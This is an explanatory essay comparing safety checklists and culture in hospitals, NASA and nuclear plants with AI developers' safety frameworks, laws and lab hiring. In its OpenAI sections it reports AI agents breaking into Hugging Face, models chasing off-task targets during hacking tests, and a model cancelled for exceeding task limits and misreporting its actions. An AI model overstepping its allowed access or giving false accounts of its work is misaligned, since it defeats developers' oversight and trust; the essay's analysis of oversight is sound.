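For *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard* (2024), Facey, Baxter and colleagues watched 51 operations at a large Ontario teaching hospital between 2017 and 2019. A nurse had to confirm each part of the checklist on a computer. The nurses often ticked every box before the surgeon had made a cut. The boxes for the debrief, a discussion at the end of the operation, were always ticked, although nurses told the researchers that "we never do debriefs".

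The nurses had good reasons to leave no box empty. An empty box came back weeks later as the nurse's error, when nobody could remember the operation, and a manager might ask for an explanation. The form did let a nurse answer "no", but most nurses didn't see that as a real option, and some thought the chart couldn't be completed that way. Surgeons usually led the checklist, and some were rude to nurses who questioned them. The hospital had given nurses a checklist they could cite when challenging their seniors, but they used it mainly to protect themselves from managers. As a result, the percentage reported to the province measured how the forms were filled in, not what happened in the operations.

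Ergonomists, who study how people and tasks fit together, distinguish work as written from work as done. When staff "work to rule" as a form of industrial action, they obey every rule exactly and the service runs much more slowly, which suggests that it normally depends on sensible departures from the rules. But some departures are dangerous, and a manager who sees only the paperwork can't tell which ones.

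In *Working to Rule, or Working Safely?* (2013), the safety researchers Andrew Hale and David Borys describe two models of rules. In the first, experts work out the safest method in advance and set limits on what everyone else may do. The rule is meant to be complete, and managers treat any departure from it as a fault to correct. In the second, a rule is a record of what skilled people have learned so far. It can't cover every case, for the reason Ryle gave about cooks, so competence includes knowing when and how to adapt it. People can learn from a departure, and it may be a reason to rewrite the rule.

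A manager who holds the first model would discipline the nurses, but one who holds the second would ask why sensible people were ticking boxes early, and might discover that the form put steps that happen several hours apart on the same screen. Facey and colleagues suggest redesigning the form, and even no longer requiring nurses to chart the checklist.

But practitioners who revise a rule can remove the part that makes it useful. Gagliardi and colleagues found that hospitals altered the checklist heavily to suit their existing habits, and often lost the moments when the whole team had to talk. Small hospitals tended to drop the introductions. Players in Weick and Gilfillan's number game similarly abandoned the complicated method, but unlike the players, the hospitals had no quick way to find out whether they had lost anything. Hale and Borys want to combine the models by having the people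 who do the work help to write and revise the rules, while the organisation keeps checking how the rules perform. Beginners may need firmer limits than experts do, and so may tasks that many strangers have to coordinate.

Both models require someone with the authority to say that a particular departure has gone too far. NASA had many such people and many written procedures for them to use.

### Following the rules to Challenger

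On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets after rubber seals called O-rings failed on a near-freezing morning. Engineers had been finding damage to O-rings for years. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed the safety rules. She had begun her research believing something like the obvious explanation, that they had broken the rules to keep to the schedule.

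The boosters' designers had not expected gas to damage the O-rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had slightly eroded one. They calculated that a ring could lose much more material and still seal, and recorded the erosion as an acceptable risk. When they found damage again, they could compare it with what they had already accepted instead of with the original design. Later, gas got past the first ring in a joint and reached the backup ring. The engineers analysed that too, and the shuttle continued to return safely.

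Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of departures from a standard because earlier departures did no visible harm. Nobody at NASA had to be reckless for this to happen. Each decision was a small step from the one before and went through a formal review with documents and signatures. NASA had also officially waived its requirement for a reliable backup in the joint. Vaughan at first took such waivers for rule-breaking, then learned that the rules included a procedure for granting them.

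The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. Their evidence was weak, since gas had also got past a ring on a warm day. NASA's managers criticised the argument as they would have at any review, where engineers were expected to support their claims with numbers. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. The engineers had worked with the joint and strongly suspected that cold made it worse, but they couldn't yet quantify that worry, and the review process offered no good way to take it into account.

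This counts heavily against the idea that more procedure would have saved the crew. The paperwork helped turn each departure into a precedent for the next. But the case gives little support to unwritten norms either, because the drift took place in a close group of competent engineers who taught one another what was normal. Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers, testified that reviews usually required them to show that a launch was safe, but that this time they had to prove it wasn't. If he was right, the custom that failed that night was unwritten.

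Writing did make the drift possible to trace. Engineers could measure the first erosion against the original design, and Vaughan could follow the later steps because NASA had kept its papers. NASA still repeated the pattern. Foam had been falling off the shuttle's fuel tank and hitting the orbiter for years when a piece fatally damaged Columbia in 2003.

The Ontario nurses' ticks had become normal in much the same way. When Facey's team discovered them, only the researchers who weren't clinicians were surprised.

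### Why nuclear plants needed more than rules

Three months after Challenger, a reactor at Chernobyl exploded during a test. The plant had operating rules, and the operators had broken some of them. The IAEA's advisory group relied largely on the Soviet account and put much of the blame on the operators in its 1986 report, which introduced the term "safety culture". More rules were unlikely to help if people had ignored the ones they already had, so regulators needed a way to discuss why staff did or didn't take rules seriously.

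The group revised its account in 1992, which somewhat changed the case for the idea. Some of the supposed violations turned out not to be violations. The reactor's design was also dangerous, and its operators knew too little about it. For example, they broke a rule that required the equivalent of at least 15 control rods in the core, but nobody had made clear to them that with too few rods the emergency shutdown could itself cause a power surge. On this account, the poor safety culture extended to the designers and officials who had known about the problem and hadn't told the operators.

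American investigators had reached a similar view before Chernobyl. The presidential commission on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, argued that safety would come from "an absorbing concern with safety", not from meeting narrow, complicated regulations. It thought regulations could become bulky enough to make plants less safe, because companies would spend their effort on compliance.

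The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio later had the kind of failure the commission had in mind. In 2002 workers there found a football-sized hole in the reactor lid. Leaking acid had eaten through the steel, leaving only a lining about a centimetre thick to hold back the cooling water. The plant had a written programme for finding and cleaning up such leaks, but staff had followed it badly for years, and managers had put off changes that would have made the lid easier to inspect.

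Stephanie Morrow and colleagues (2014) surveyed staff at nearly all American nuclear plants and compared the answers with the plants' records. Plants where staff described a stronger safety culture tended to perform better on several measures. The correlations were modest, and staff may simply think well of a plant because it runs smoothly. The survey is still better evidence than blaming every accident on "poor safety culture" afterwards, which makes the term mean little more than "had an accident".

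### When the document stands in for the culture

Regulators who wanted more than rules then had to explain what they wanted, so they wrote definitions, principles and lists of the traits of a healthy safety culture. Companies did the same with their values. A list of traits can help people notice what is missing, but it is also easy to copy and display without following it.

In July 2000 the energy company Enron issued a 64-page code of ethics. Its official values were respect, integrity, communication and excellence. It went bankrupt the following year after an enormous accounting fraud. One scandal proves little about values statements in general, but *The Value of Corporate Culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2015) found no link between the values that large American companies advertise and how well they perform. Companies whose employees thought top managers were trustworthy and ethical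 did tend to perform better. Success may make managers look more trustworthy than they are, so this doesn't show that honesty improves performance. It does suggest that employees' views are a better guide to a company's culture than the values it advertises.

A values document can do harm if leaders believe it. If it says that everyone is free to challenge a decision, a manager who takes this as fact may read silence in a meeting as agreement, and assume that the one person who complains of being ignored has misunderstood. This makes the problem harder to raise than it would be in a firm that made no such claim. Senior people are the most likely to make this mistake, because colleagues rarely ignore them.

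Even so, a written promise gives people something to quote when they complain and outsiders something to check. The Ontario checklist did this despite the false ticks. Because it called for a discussion at the end of every operation, researchers who saw a surgeon leave without one knew that something was missing, which they would not have known at a hospital with no checklist.

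## What do AI developers' safety frameworks say, and do they bind?

Safety frameworks are written promises of this kind. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies that have published one. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish a framework, and four more agreed later, so several had not yet done so.

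### How a framework works

A framework begins with a list of catastrophic dangers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers dangers such as weapons that could kill on a huge scale and AI models that sabotage their developers' work, and leaves lesser harms to other policies.

For each danger, the company sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it promises stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses two levels, High and Critical. Samadi explains in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* that a High rating requires safeguards before release, while a Critical rating also requires them during development. Safeguards during development matter because a dangerous model can do harm before release if someone steals it or if it takes harmful actions during training.

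The company then tests its new models. Evaluators can't let a model help build a real biological weapon, so they rely on substitutes such as knowledge questions and supervised laboratory work. The results are often unclear. In a post explaining the latest rewrite of its framework, Anthropic (2026) reports that its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but those results were also ambiguous, and by the time such a trial ends, the company has a stronger model.

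If a model reaches a threshold, or the company can't rule out that it has, the company applies safeguards. Anthropic's safeguards against ordinary chemical and biological weapons include classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), rewards for outsiders who find a way past them, and measures against theft of the model. Google DeepMind's process has more stages. Samadi's *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* describes early-warning tests, an estimate of the risk without safeguards, a second estimate with them, and a decision on whether to accept the remaining risk.

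| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Misuse; automated AI research; misalignment |
| Levels | Two for weapons, one for each other danger | High and Critical | Tracked and Critical |
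| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and a trust | Company leaders, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group, with oversight by a board committee | An internal governance review |
| Who amends | The board, after those two officers propose a change and it consults the trust | Company leaders, by the same route | The company |

"Misaligned" here means pursuing aims the developer didn't intend. The trust in Anthropic's column, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, comes closest to an outside check. Anthropic needs the trust's approval to go ahead when its justification is largely that rivals already pose similar risks. To change the policy itself, the board only has to consult the trust.

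Unlike OpenAI's, Anthropic's table has no threshold for cyberattacks. The finding that slowed OpenAI down in August 2026 therefore would not have crossed any threshold in Anthropic's policy on its own.

### One threshold, phrase by phrase

That finding concerned OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets the threshold if it can find unknown security flaws and build attacks on them ("zero-day exploits"), or if it can plan and carry out a whole attack when a person supplies only the aim. Much of the definition's wording calls for judgement.

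| Phrase | What somebody has to decide |
|---|---|
| "functional" | How reliably an attack must work |
| "of all severity levels" | Whether one example at each level is enough |
| "many" | How many |
| "hardened" | How good the target's defences must be |
| "critical systems" | Whether a web browser counts, or only something like a power grid |
| "without human intervention" | Whether setting up the model's tools is an intervention |
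| "end-to-end" | Where an attack begins and ends |
| "novel" | Whether a new combination of old tricks is new |
| "high level" | How vague the person's instruction must be |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why the company decided that a model called Astra met this definition. Astra scored 100% on a test of building attacks from known flaws, but it might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore tested it on 20 newer flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

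These public examples cover a browser and an operating system, which may not count as "many". OpenAI chose the more cautious reading. A company in more of a hurry could have relied on the same wording and waited for a third system, and no outsider could have shown that it was wrong.

Numerical thresholds still require judgement. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a doubling in the speed of AI progress. In its worked example, a normal year brings a ninefold gain and a doubled one brings an 81-fold gain. But somebody must still judge whether it is "plausible" that automation caused much of the increase. Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Ryle's argument about rules applies here too, since each clarification also takes judgement to apply.

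### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Later versions kept the principle, though a footnote in the 2024 version already allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a rival passed a threshold without comparable protection.

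Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this commitment with two lists. The first contains what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do. The second contains the measures it thinks the whole industry would have to take to keep the risk low, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The lists differ widely at the highest threshold. Under the second list, the industry should be able to make a strong argument that neither a leading state's spies nor a company's own chief executive could use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plans at that level include ambitious security research, full records of its AI development, and public reports with an outside reviewer.

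Some of Anthropic's promises to delay remain in an appendix. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone in building a model that can automate AI research, it will wait until it has a strong argument for safety. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until it matches them. It acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds. In April it added that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, but it already had that freedom, and the addition does not commit it to pausing.

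Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. The thresholds had proved ambiguous, so crossing one would not persuade governments or rivals to act. Politics had turned against regulation. And a single company might be unable to put the safeguards for later levels in place; a RAND report on protecting models from the most capable states had concluded that the necessary security was "currently not possible". Anthropic also argues that if a careful company stops development alone, careless ones will determine how fast AI develops.

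The last argument is serious, but Anthropic says in the policy that the situation this argument describes "has not yet arisen". It changed the promise in advance, as its models approached the point where keeping it might be expensive. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) reported in the policy's change log that its newest model had not crossed the threshold for automated research, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It rewrote the policy two weeks later.

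Chris Painter of METR told *Time* magazine that he worried danger could grow gradually without setting off an alarm at a company that no longer has a fixed threshold. Vaughan described much the same process at NASA. Anthropic had already retreated from its policy in smaller ways. After the policy's first year, the company disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of other tests. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025, eight days before it activated its next safeguards, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves those safeguards had to stop.

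Each change came with a sensible explanation, as the waivers at NASA did. In Hale and Borys's view, an organisation ought to revise rules that don't work. Anthropic keeps the old versions of its policy online, so anyone can easily measure the drift by comparing the current policy with the original promise rather than with the previous version.

The policy also had effects before the rewrite. In 2025, Anthropic was unsure whether a model had reached the weapons threshold but applied the stricter safeguards anyway. Anthropic says the policy made its teams build better classifiers, which it has kept.

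### OpenAI and the word "Critical"

OpenAI stopped several things in the summer of 2026 for different reasons, although its decisions look like the opposite case, in which a company stops because its framework required it to.

In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI responded by halting work in its research clusters that let models run code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, on the models it planned to release next. OpenAI's September account attributes this pause to the break-in, and no capability threshold had required it.

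OpenAI applied the framework on 7 August. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. Astra had played no part in the break-in. OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra unless the work met new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously slowed down one of its own models over cyber risks.

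OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, that its largest planned training run was still on hold and that many Astra projects hadn't resumed. New monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored work needed.

The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and said in the same post that its safeguards would "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning.

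There was some evidence for those safeguards, but it was mixed. When OpenAI set hard hacking tasks with tempting targets nearby, the previous model went after the targets in 56% of tests and Astra never did. When tested with attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Astra itself therefore failed to refuse about one in twelve, though OpenAI has further layers of protection behind the model. OpenAI itself judged whether this was sufficient, and the answer depends on what "sufficiently" means.

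AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already objected in 2025 that the framework didn't specify how confident the company must be in its safeguards, and so "isn't much of a commitment". The objection proved partly right. The framework gave OpenAI a reason to stop but didn't set a clear standard for starting again.

It is also hard to know how much of the delay the framework caused, because OpenAI might have slowed down anyway after the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes a post in which Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that it had always said it would act "if we felt" that abilities were outrunning safety. The thresholds do depend on the company's own judgment, as that phrase implies, though Altman may not have meant to make that point.

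Critics had other grounds for suspicion. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for the framework in July, which OpenAI denies. On 18 August, with Astra's rating still undecided, the company announced that it would revise the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes the revision as a response to that summer's events. Revising the framework just as it started to apply invites the suspicion that OpenAI wanted to weaken it. OpenAI said it wanted the framework to cover training as well as release, and the extra monitoring it was already paying for supports that.

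### The cancelled launch

At the end of September OpenAI cancelled the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the company cancelled the model because it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within the limits of its task and the other of reporting truthfully what it had done. OpenAI gave up a model that people expected to be a major improvement, above all in working without human help, as Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*.

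Neither evaluation measures any of the dangerous abilities that OpenAI tracks. The previous Astra had gone on sale with a Critical rating, so that rating alone would not have kept its successor off the market. The framework may have mattered indirectly, because OpenAI requires protection against unauthorised actions by any model with Critical hacking skills. But it set no limit on how much worse a model could be than its predecessor. People at OpenAI looked at the results and decided that the decline was too large.

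That makes the cancellation weaker evidence than the August delay that the framework binds, though it better shows that somebody at OpenAI was willing to give up a launch. The motive could have been conscience or fear of a second public disaster. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to document the safety of any large reinforcement learning run before continuing it. It added that it was still working on a framework to "codify these practices", so the practices came before the written rules. The old ratings were still in use in November, when OpenAI launched another Astra model with a Critical rating for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

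### When the promises hold

The promises differed in how hard they were to keep. Anthropic says it put its 2025 safeguards in place "at reasonable costs". OpenAI could satisfy its Critical requirements with a few weeks' delay and a lot of computing power. Both companies kept those promises. The promise that Anthropic withdrew might have stopped its work indefinitely, since it doubted that any company could meet the requirements alone. Three cases don't establish a rule, but they fit the unflattering idea that a framework binds a company only until compliance becomes too burdensome, though Anthropic was at least open about where its limit lay.

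A developer's safety commitments may also depend on what its rivals do. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided this doesn't raise the overall risk. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. Nitobe traced bushido to rivals' need for a common standard. Clauses like OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's give each developer a reason to watch for the first one to relax its safeguards.

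In August 2026 no such common standard was visible. Axios noted that while OpenAI was slowing down, Anthropic, which has the more cautious reputation, published a 186-page report and said no pause was necessary if it followed the safeguards in it. Both companies may have been right about their own models, but their frameworks track different dangers, so outsiders have no common scale for comparing the two decisions.

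### What the law requires in writing

California's SB 53 made part of this voluntary practice mandatory. It applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. A violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million, which is small for companies of this size.

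Amendments made New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, similar to the Californian law. The act allows only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office to oversee developers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which carries fines. Its safety chapter asks for much more detail. METR (2025), which maps what each regime expects a framework to contain, notes that signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework. They must therefore keep up with the best practice in the field, including practices developed after they signed.

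The chapter is also the only one of the three texts that deals directly with culture. Under Measure 8.3, companies should promote a "healthy risk culture", and the measure lists signs of one. In such a culture, leaders set the tone, and staff can challenge decisions about serious risks and have enough independence and the right incentives to avoid taking too many. Anonymous surveys find that people are comfortable raising concerns and know where to take them. People use the internal reporting channels, and their reports are acted on. The surveys are the most promising item because they collect employees' accounts of what happens, not managers' descriptions of the policy. A company can still tick this box, as Ontario's nurses ticked theirs, by running the survey and ignoring the answers.

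Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document for regulators. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains that the company's Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. California's SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes under that law, so a promise that appears only in a voluntary document is probably harder for the state to enforce. The state could still object if a company made a materially false statement about the dangers of its models or how it manages them.

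### What an employee can cite

Unlike Nitobe's samurai, Anthropic employees have several pages of written rules to cite. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, they can report a suspected breach anonymously and choose between at least two recipients, one of them an executive who doesn't answer to the officer in charge of the policy. Complaints about that officer can go to a board member. The company promises to investigate reports, protect the people who make them from retaliation, and update the board every quarter. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticise a company, to stop anyone raising safety concerns in public. Since early 2026, employees who are unsure whether something is a breach have also been able to ask informally.

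These are promises by an employer, but SB 53 gives some employees rights they can enforce in court. A company may not punish them for telling the authorities or a manager that its work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that it has broken the law. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their report.

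The main weakness of these protections is that they cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. An engineer on a product team who notices something alarming has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mostly protects reports of lawbreaking and so may not cover reports of dangers that are legal. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, though the state's general labour law fills some of the gap. The EU code asks signatories to remind workers of their whistleblower policy every year and not to retaliate against those who take well-founded concerns to the authorities.

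The frameworks' wording also makes it hard to call a bad judgment a violation. Suppose an evaluator at Anthropic thinks a colleague's argument that a model is safe is weak. The policy requires a risk assessment, and it requires the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to judge whether that assessment is adequate. Both steps have been done. The same officer also makes the "judgment calls on policy interpretation". The evaluator could complain about a missing step, much as a nurse can point to a skipped item on a checklist, but can hardly accuse anyone of breaking the rules by judging badly. An outside firm reviews each year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but that review also excludes "substantive outcomes".

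A charter can be worth having even if its author can amend it. English subjects could cite Magna Carta against a king, although kings reissued it with clauses missing. But because the author can amend it, the most useful promise to a dissenter is a promise to publish changes. Anthropic must release each new version of its framework by the day it takes effect, with a list of changes, so an employee who lost an argument can at least show what the rule used to be.

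### What the frameworks leave out

The frameworks leave out details, starting with how to test models. Anthropic's first policy told evaluators to use 1% of a model's training compute to draw out its abilities, and to leave a sixfold margin before the next threshold. Its second policy replaced these figures with a general instruction to match the effort of a likely attacker. The old figures were crude, but anybody could check them. Judging how much effort an attacker would make takes experience of similar attempts, which people gain mostly by working with those who already have it.

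The basic techniques missing from Anthropic's early tests belong in the same category. These included letting a model reason in writing before it answers, and giving it several attempts and keeping the best. Practitioners knew both techniques and could have described either in a sentence. The position of the capacitor in Collins's laser was a similar detail.

Other omissions concern conduct. Under the monitoring rules that OpenAI described in August 2026, the most serious alarms page its safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is an excellent rule, and it helps the person on duty more than anything in the definition of Critical. But it can't settle how certain that person should be that an alarm is false when there have already been four false alarms that night and a pause would interrupt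 a colleague's expensive training run. The decision will probably depend more on what was said to the last person who stopped a run than on the rule.

The frameworks do serve a purpose inside the companies. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, helped METR develop the idea of such frameworks in 2023. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he recalls that the first goal was to create "forcing functions", deadlines that would make companies work urgently on safeguards. If a company can't release a model until its classifiers work, the classifier team gets people and money. Anthropic says its policy made clear to a "large and growing organization" how important such work is.

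Most of the content in the current frameworks, such as risk reports, external reviews, recommendations to the industry and legal definitions, is meant to help outsiders judge a company or help its leaders justify a decision. A new engineer could learn from the frameworks which catastrophes the company worries about, but very little about how to do the job.

Until July 2026, Anthropic promised to share its full risk reports with all staff who had regular security clearance. It now promises the full reports to at least 200 people and lightly redacted versions to the rest, because some material is too sensitive to circulate widely, "especially in light of the company's ongoing growth".

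## How are safety norms passed on inside AI labs?

New staff at OpenAI or Anthropic have to learn from colleagues what the safety frameworks leave out, but outsiders know little about how this happens. No sociologist seems to have spent eighteen months in an AI lab, as Bosk did among surgeons. Most public accounts come from former employees, the journalists who interviewed them, and the companies themselves. People who leave in protest tend to remember the failures, and companies want to look careful. These accounts rarely include engineers who are content or who quietly cut corners.

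### Founders and first hires

Anthropic began with people who already agreed with one another. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. Some of Nolan's sources add that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, didn't get on. The company had a safety team before it had a product. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good and came to see AI as one of the most neglected dangers.

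These recruits already held the norm when they arrived, like the chief petty officers who join an aircraft carrier from other ships. But the chiefs had practised it on those ships, while many of Anthropic's recruits had mostly read and argued about AI, and may never have had to tell a colleague to switch something off.

Anthropic still hires for conviction, and its application forms ask candidates to explain why they want to work there. This is a weak filter, since candidates can prepare their answers or have Claude write them.

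The founders also teach in person. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he spent between a third and 40% of his time on the company's culture. Every two weeks he spoke to the whole staff from a document of a few pages. Employees can more easily cite these talks in an argument because they know everyone else has heard them too. But Amodei can't see how each employee acts afterward, so managers and colleagues have to correct mistakes.

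OpenAI has lost more of its founding group. After John Schulman left in August 2024, only three of its eleven founders remained. If newcomers learn from what respected seniors do, those at OpenAI learn mostly from people who joined after the company had become a commercial success.

### Fellowships and reviews

Staff at some labs train people in something close to an apprenticeship. MATS, an independent programme that began in 2021, pairs junior researchers with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere for about ten weeks. It reports that about 80% of those who finished before 2025 still work on AI safety. Anthropic's own fellowship, which began in 2025, lasts several months, and the company says more than 40% of the first group later joined full-time.

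A fellow starts with a real but limited project and gets regular criticism from someone experienced, as Lave and Wenger's tailors did. The company also sees how the fellow behaves when an experiment fails, which is much more informative than an essay about motives. But fellows mostly work on publishable research with models that outsiders can also use. They learn how to design a good experiment but may never see anyone decide whether to delay a launch. The schemes are also small and train safety researchers, a minority of the people a growing AI company hires.

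Everyone else probably learns more from internal reviews. Before a major launch, someone has to collect the evidence that the model is safe by asking each team what it tested. A team that has been through this twice knows how long the company will wait for an answer. It also knows what the reviewers will ask, and often does the work beforehand.

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025 after a year, wrote an unusually calm account of working there. He thought more people worked on safety than outsiders assumed, though mostly on practical problems such as hate speech, self-harm and bioweapons rather than on AI that seeks power. He also helped build and launch a coding product in seven weeks, often working until close to midnight. Because he enjoyed the work, he is a better witness to the pace than someone who resigned over it, but he worked on a product and saw the safety teams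 from outside.

### People who change employers

People also take habits with them when they change jobs. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, moved to Anthropic in 2024. Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's safety research on mental health, followed in early 2026. In February 2026, OpenAI hired its head of preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, from Anthropic.

SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks technology workers' careers, estimated in 2025 that an OpenAI engineer was eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as an Anthropic engineer was to leave for OpenAI. For Google DeepMind, the ratio was about eleven to one. If the most safety-minded people are among those who move, safety norms grow stronger at Anthropic and weaker at the other labs. That is worrying if the greatest danger comes from the least careful developer.

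The law affects how quickly people can move between labs. Californian courts generally refuse to enforce agreements not to work for a competitor, but Business Insider reported in 2025 that some of DeepMind's British staff had to wait up to a year on full pay before joining one. The field changes every few months, so some of what they knew would be out of date by then, but a habit of reporting their own mistakes would still be useful.

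A person who changes employers is a newcomer, even in a senior role. The laser builders Collins studied could show a visitor where to put the capacitor, and the working laser confirmed the advice. The value of a habit of stopping to check is harder to demonstrate, and new colleagues may correct the habit instead of adopting it.

### How many people, and for how long?

The companies publish few figures about their staff, so the table below combines press reports, remarks by employees and SignalFire's estimates. OpenAI's 2023 count comes from a letter that nearly all its employees signed, and its later counts come from French-Owen and the Financial Times. Anthropic's counts come from The New York Times, Nolan, and Amodei's interview with Patel. Google's parent company doesn't report DeepMind's staff separately, but Time wrote in 2024 that about 200 people who had signed a letter against military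 contracts made up about 5% of the division, which implies a staff of about 4,000.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 770 (November) | 160 (July) | – |
| 2024 | – | – | about 4,000 (May) |
| 2025 | over 3,000 (July) | – | – |
| 2026 | about 4,500 (March) | about 2,500 (February), over 5,000 (November) | – |
| Still there after two years (2025 estimate) | 67% | 80% | 78% |

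By these estimates, Anthropic was losing about 11% of its people a year and OpenAI about 18%, both well below an aircraft carrier's 30%. Growth, far more than departures, explains why so many of the staff are new. French-Owen calculated that after one year he had been at OpenAI longer than 70% of his colleagues. Even if nobody had left in the meantime, at least half of Anthropic's staff in November 2026 had joined since February. The 160 people who worked there in July 2023 would now make up about 3% of the company if all of them had stayed.

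The dilution formula gives a rough idea of how much such growth could reduce the share of staff who hold a norm. From July 2023 to November 2026, Anthropic's headcount grew by a factor of almost 2.8 a year. If everyone held the norm at the start, a tenth of the staff left each year, and teaching worked 80% of the time when the teacher held the norm, the share would have fallen to about 61% by the end of that period. It would have fallen to 89% if teaching worked 95% of the time, and to about a third if it worked 60% of the time.

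Recruits' existing beliefs change the result just as much. If 30% of recruits had arrived with the norm, 78% of the staff would hold it now. If 70% had, the share of staff holding it would never drop below 92%, however fast the company grew. These figures are not estimates of Anthropic's real culture, because nobody has measured how well its staff teach or what its recruits believe. But they show that a company hiring at this speed depends heavily on finding people who already hold the norm.

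Recruits who already hold the norm may be getting harder to find. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community", and that many researchers he knows think it is the company most likely to get everyone killed. If people with those views stop applying, Anthropic loses the recruits who used to bring the norm with them. Adler speaks for only part of the community, and he now runs an organisation that sets standards for AI companies.

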